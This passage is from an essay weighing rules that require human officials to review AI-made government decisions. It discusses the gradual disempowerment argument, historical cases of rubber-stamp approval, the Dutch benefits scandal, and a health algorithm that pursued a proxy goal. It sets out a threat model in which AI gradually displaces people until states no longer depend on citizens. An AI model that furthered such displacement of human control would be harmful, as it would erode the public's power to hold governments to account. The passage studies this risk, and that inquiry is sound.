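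These changes had different causes. The EU's technical standards were not ready, and a new US administration had taken office. Some rules also survived, since OMB kept its April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI and the EU's governments have so far declined to turn the ban in Article 22 into a permission. Still, legislators have little reason to repeal a rule that constrains nobody, so the repeals suggest that somebody expected these duties to be a real constraint.

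New York kept the job protections, which unions supported, but dropped the review duty. The benefits claimants who would have gained from the review have no comparable organization. This is only one state, but if such rules survive mainly where a union defends them, they will protect officials' jobs more reliably than the public's right to a considered decision.

### An official who can refuse

People who want stronger rules value officials for more than catching errors. A legislature can question a named official, and an official who receives an unlawful instruction can refuse it or report it. A developer can train an AI system to refuse such instructions too, but the agency may be able to switch to one that complies.

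Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people partly because people vote, and partly because governments cannot function without them. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can hesitate to follow orders. If AI does more of this work, the state loses some of its practical reasons to keep the public's support. Elections may continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to enact, how to write them and what existing law means.

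Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. They argue that the outcome doesn't require an AI system to seize power or anybody to plan it, because each agency saves money and leaders gain staff who do not "challenge authority based on personal convictions". Employers and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. For example, an agency might stop training new referees because it expects a better drafting tool next year.

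A country is unlikely to lose its democracy because one pension office uses software to calculate pensions. The argument concerns the combined effect of nearly every office making the same sensible choice, which no single agency's cost estimate will include. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, this is a good reason to have a general law instead of letting each agency judge for itself. It is a weaker reason to protect any particular post, since most of the dependence they describe comes from taxes, military service and public cooperation.

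*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume AI will keep advancing unhindered, when societies often obstruct new technology. The objection applies best to the most extreme outcomes, such as a state that no longer needs people. It matters less for agencies, because AI can already read files and draft rulings. Rules requiring human judgment are also one way societies obstruct new technology, so anyone reassured by the objection has a reason to keep them.

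Niu shows how a person can keep formal authority but stop making the decisions. In 1380 China's first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to make every decision himself. This left him with far more paperwork than he could read, so the court created secretaries who attached a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve a reply or write a different one, but according to the official history, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed. A law requiring a human signature on every decision would have made no difference, because the emperor was already approving each reply.

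In an older story from Niu's study, Zhao Gao, a chief minister of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some said nothing, and some said it was a deer. He later had the last group prosecuted, and the rest were terrified of him. An official's right to contradict a machine is similarly worth little if using it can end a career, which is one reason the move to at-will federal posts matters here.

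These stories illustrate a mechanism but do not show how often it operates today. Niu's statistical test covers only ten democracies, and the only version with a statistically significant result used six. A better modern example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm that flagged possible fraud and treated dual nationality as a warning sign. Officers could in theory review each file, but Niu writes that a family could hardly escape the label once it had been applied. A parliamentary inquiry found an unprecedented injustice.

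The Dutch case supports Niu's claim that formal authority is not enough. It also counts against the hope that officials will refuse to take part in an injustice, because officials were in place and the harm continued. Niu therefore proposes much more than requiring an official's signature. A system would have to record the relevant documents it found and left out, make officials pause and look at the evidence in high-stakes cases, and present the argument against its own recommendation.

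### The case for a better machine

On the other side, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argue in *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot* that government uses of AI fit well within existing law, so there is no need for alarm. In a summary of their longer study, they expect machine learning to make decisions more accurate, less biased and more efficient (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017). They also want agencies to keep ways for officials to show the public empathy. An agency could do that by keeping people to listen and explain, even if they no longer made the decisions.

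Huq considers the main arguments for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports a general right. The argument from accuracy fails, in Huq's view, because a reviewer adds errors as well as removing them. Several studies found that forecasts of reoffending became less accurate when officials adjusted them. When federal judges gained more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges grew, and in some places nearly doubled. The sentencing example is weaker evidence than the forecasting studies, because judges can differ more without being wrong more often. The research that favored letting trained prison staff overrule the model also counts against Huq's argument.

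Appeals to a person may not help either, because the people with the best cases are not always the ones who appeal. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* imagines wealthy parents who contest their children's correctly low grades. If flawed human reviewers give in, the number of errors rises. Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a system that is accurate and respects due process, privacy and equality. Reviewers would check the system's performance across all its cases and fix it for everyone.

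Huq also doubts that human decisions are always more dignified. A claimant may find it humiliating to describe her debts to a stranger who ranks her in five minutes and may dislike her. Coglianese agrees in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and points out that eBay customers who have used the company's automated system for settling disputes are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. The comparison is imperfect because benefits claimants, unlike eBay customers, usually can't go elsewhere. But it does show that people do not always want a human to deal with their problem.

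Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that swapping a person for a machine changes the decision itself, because automated systems favor facts that are easy to count and many facts about people's lives are not. Language models weaken this reply, since they can read a letter from a doctor or a landlord as well as figures. Solove and Matsumi also argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle. Huq partly agrees, since he would keep machines away from morally charged choices. Both sides could therefore accept that a person should decide how strictly to house a frightened teenager. They disagree mostly about routine decisions, which are much more numerous.

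For those decisions, the realistic alternative to AI may be no review at all. Caputo uses the term "scrutability tax" for the delay, cost and defensive paperwork that accumulated procedure imposes on agencies and the public. He hopes that AI will let courts, Congress and the public query large records much more cheaply than they can now. AI could also let agencies themselves review more. If the benefits office had only ten officials and no AI, it could decide one claim in 60. The other claimants would have to wait, and an imperfect AI decision this week may be worth more to them than a careful human one in several years.

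The best reply is that the government chose the shortage. A government that dismisses 110 of 120 reviewers and then says it has too few people for human review is using its own dismissals to justify going without that review. This reply is fair where the agency recently had enough staff, but it doesn't help much with work that no agency ever had the staff to do, such as closely reading every one of 700,000 public comments.

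### If the AI is accurate

If AI reaches the answer the statute requires more often than experienced staff do, the argument that people will catch its errors is much weaker. Having a person review every file would cost money and might make the results worse.

However, accuracy does not weaken Kulveit and colleagues' argument and may strengthen it, because governments will replace more people when AI does the work well. The need for an official who answers for value choices also remains.

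Agencies also have a practical reason to keep some experts, which is to check that their AI is accurate and stays accurate when the law or people's circumstances change. An agency can test a forecast of reoffending by waiting to see who reoffends, but no later event shows whether a benefits claim was decided correctly, so it needs people who can decide a sample of claims without the AI. It could compare the results with another company's AI instead, but two models trained on similar material may make the same mistake.

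### If it is accurate but pursues the wrong goal

An AI system can be very good at the wrong task. Niu mentions a widely used health care algorithm meant to find the patients with the greatest medical needs. Its designers had it predict costs as a stand-in for need, and it consistently gave sicker Black patients too low a priority. The problem stayed largely invisible until outside researchers examined the system.

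A reviewer who checked each cost forecast for accuracy would have missed this. A nurse who knew the patients might have noticed that sick people were ranking too low, but only among her own patients. The researchers found the pattern by looking at the whole system, which supports Huq's preference for that kind of review.

Huq's approach is less secure when the people in charge want the wrong goal. Suppose the head of the benefits office wants to spend less and has a model trained to find eligible claimants who are unlikely to appeal if the office refuses them. The model might be extremely accurate. An auditor who tested it against the office's own target would give it a good report, and few complaints would arrive, because the model chose people who do not complain. (Huq's own standard would condemn this model, since it denies people their rights. The difficulty is getting someone to apply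 the standard.)

In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) suggests that well-designed algorithms could be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than officials, who may quietly put their own preferences ahead of the legislature's. Kulveit and colleagues fear much the same faithfulness, because a perfectly obedient staff removes a check on whoever gives the orders. Both are right, because obedient software is an improvement when staff would obstruct lawful instructions and a danger when they would object to unlawful ones.

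Caputo notes that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people. Investigators can rerun a model on old cases and compare the results, whereas a manager who hints that refusals help officials get promoted may leave no written record. But someone outside the chain of command has to get access to the model, and they usually need an insider to give them a reason to ask for it.

The case for keeping people is therefore strongest for officials who know the work, see enough cases to notice a pattern and can report it without losing their jobs. Ten reviewers with a minute per claim don't fit that description. The benefits office would need 30 officials to decide 5% of its claims by hand, and they would come much closer because they could compare their own results with the machine's. At $100,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year, and the office would still save $8 million of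 the $11 million it wanted to save.
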